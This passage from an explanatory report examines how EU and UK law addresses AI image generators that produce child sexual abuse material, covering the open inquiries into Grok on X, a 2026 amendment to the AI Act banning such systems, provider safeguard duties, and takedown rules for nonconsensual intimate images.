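The European Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her commentary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it.

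Some of the evidence about xAI's practices comes from its critics and opponents in court. Vergnolle cites unproven allegations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and left out standard safeguards. She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. SpaceX, now Grok's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, according to Clubic.

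As of early December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had published a finding on how Grok's safeguards worked or why they failed. The best public evidence remains the outside counts of the images, which don't describe the system that made them.

### New legal duties for providers

The EU has since imposed a duty that bears directly on leakage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban certain systems that generate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by putting a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

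- the system's intended purpose is to generate such material;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second case can cover a general image generator not designed for abuse. Its provider must take reasonable technical measures to reliably prevent such output, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The regulation's introduction lists suitable measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. It describes measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

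The rule for users is narrower and covers only people who use a system in order to generate CSAM. The introduction expressly excludes accidental generation, so someone who asks for a picture of an adult and receives a childlike figure does not break this ban, though other laws may still apply. Providers have no such exclusion, so they are mainly responsible for preventing leakage.

The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, so it is less clear how rare a failure must be to be legally acceptable. If a model fails once in 10,000 images, an individual user may never see a failure, but a developer could reproduce one by generating enough images. Whether a regulator would call that failure "reproducible" is an open question. An audit of the apparent ages of adults in ordinary portraits would at least give a company evidence to offer. Without such measurements, it would struggle to show that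 its safeguards work.

Open-weight models are harder to correct after release because the provider cannot add an output filter to downloaded copies. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the way the provider distributed the system, and the introduction gives open-source releases as an example. The provider's duty after release may therefore be lighter in practice, but it must still have adequate safeguards at release. The introduction also allows red teaming to check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence.

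The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines could clarify what counts as an adequate safeguard. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026).

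*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, describes a provisional agreement of June 2026 that would update EU criminal law to cover AI-generated CSAM and systems built to produce it. The agreement still needs formal adoption. A temporary EU framework allows online services to voluntarily detect and report CSAM until April 2028.

British law covers a chatbot's images more fully once someone shares them. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated image posted on a social network like any other user post. A chatbot falls outside the act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A service that allows adult sexual images doesn't meet the last condition, so it isn't exempt.

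*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and the UK now also require platforms to remove nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. These rules help people whose photographs someone has altered, as happened on X. They offer little protection against leakage, because a purely synthetic figure depicts no real person who could find the image and ask for its removal.
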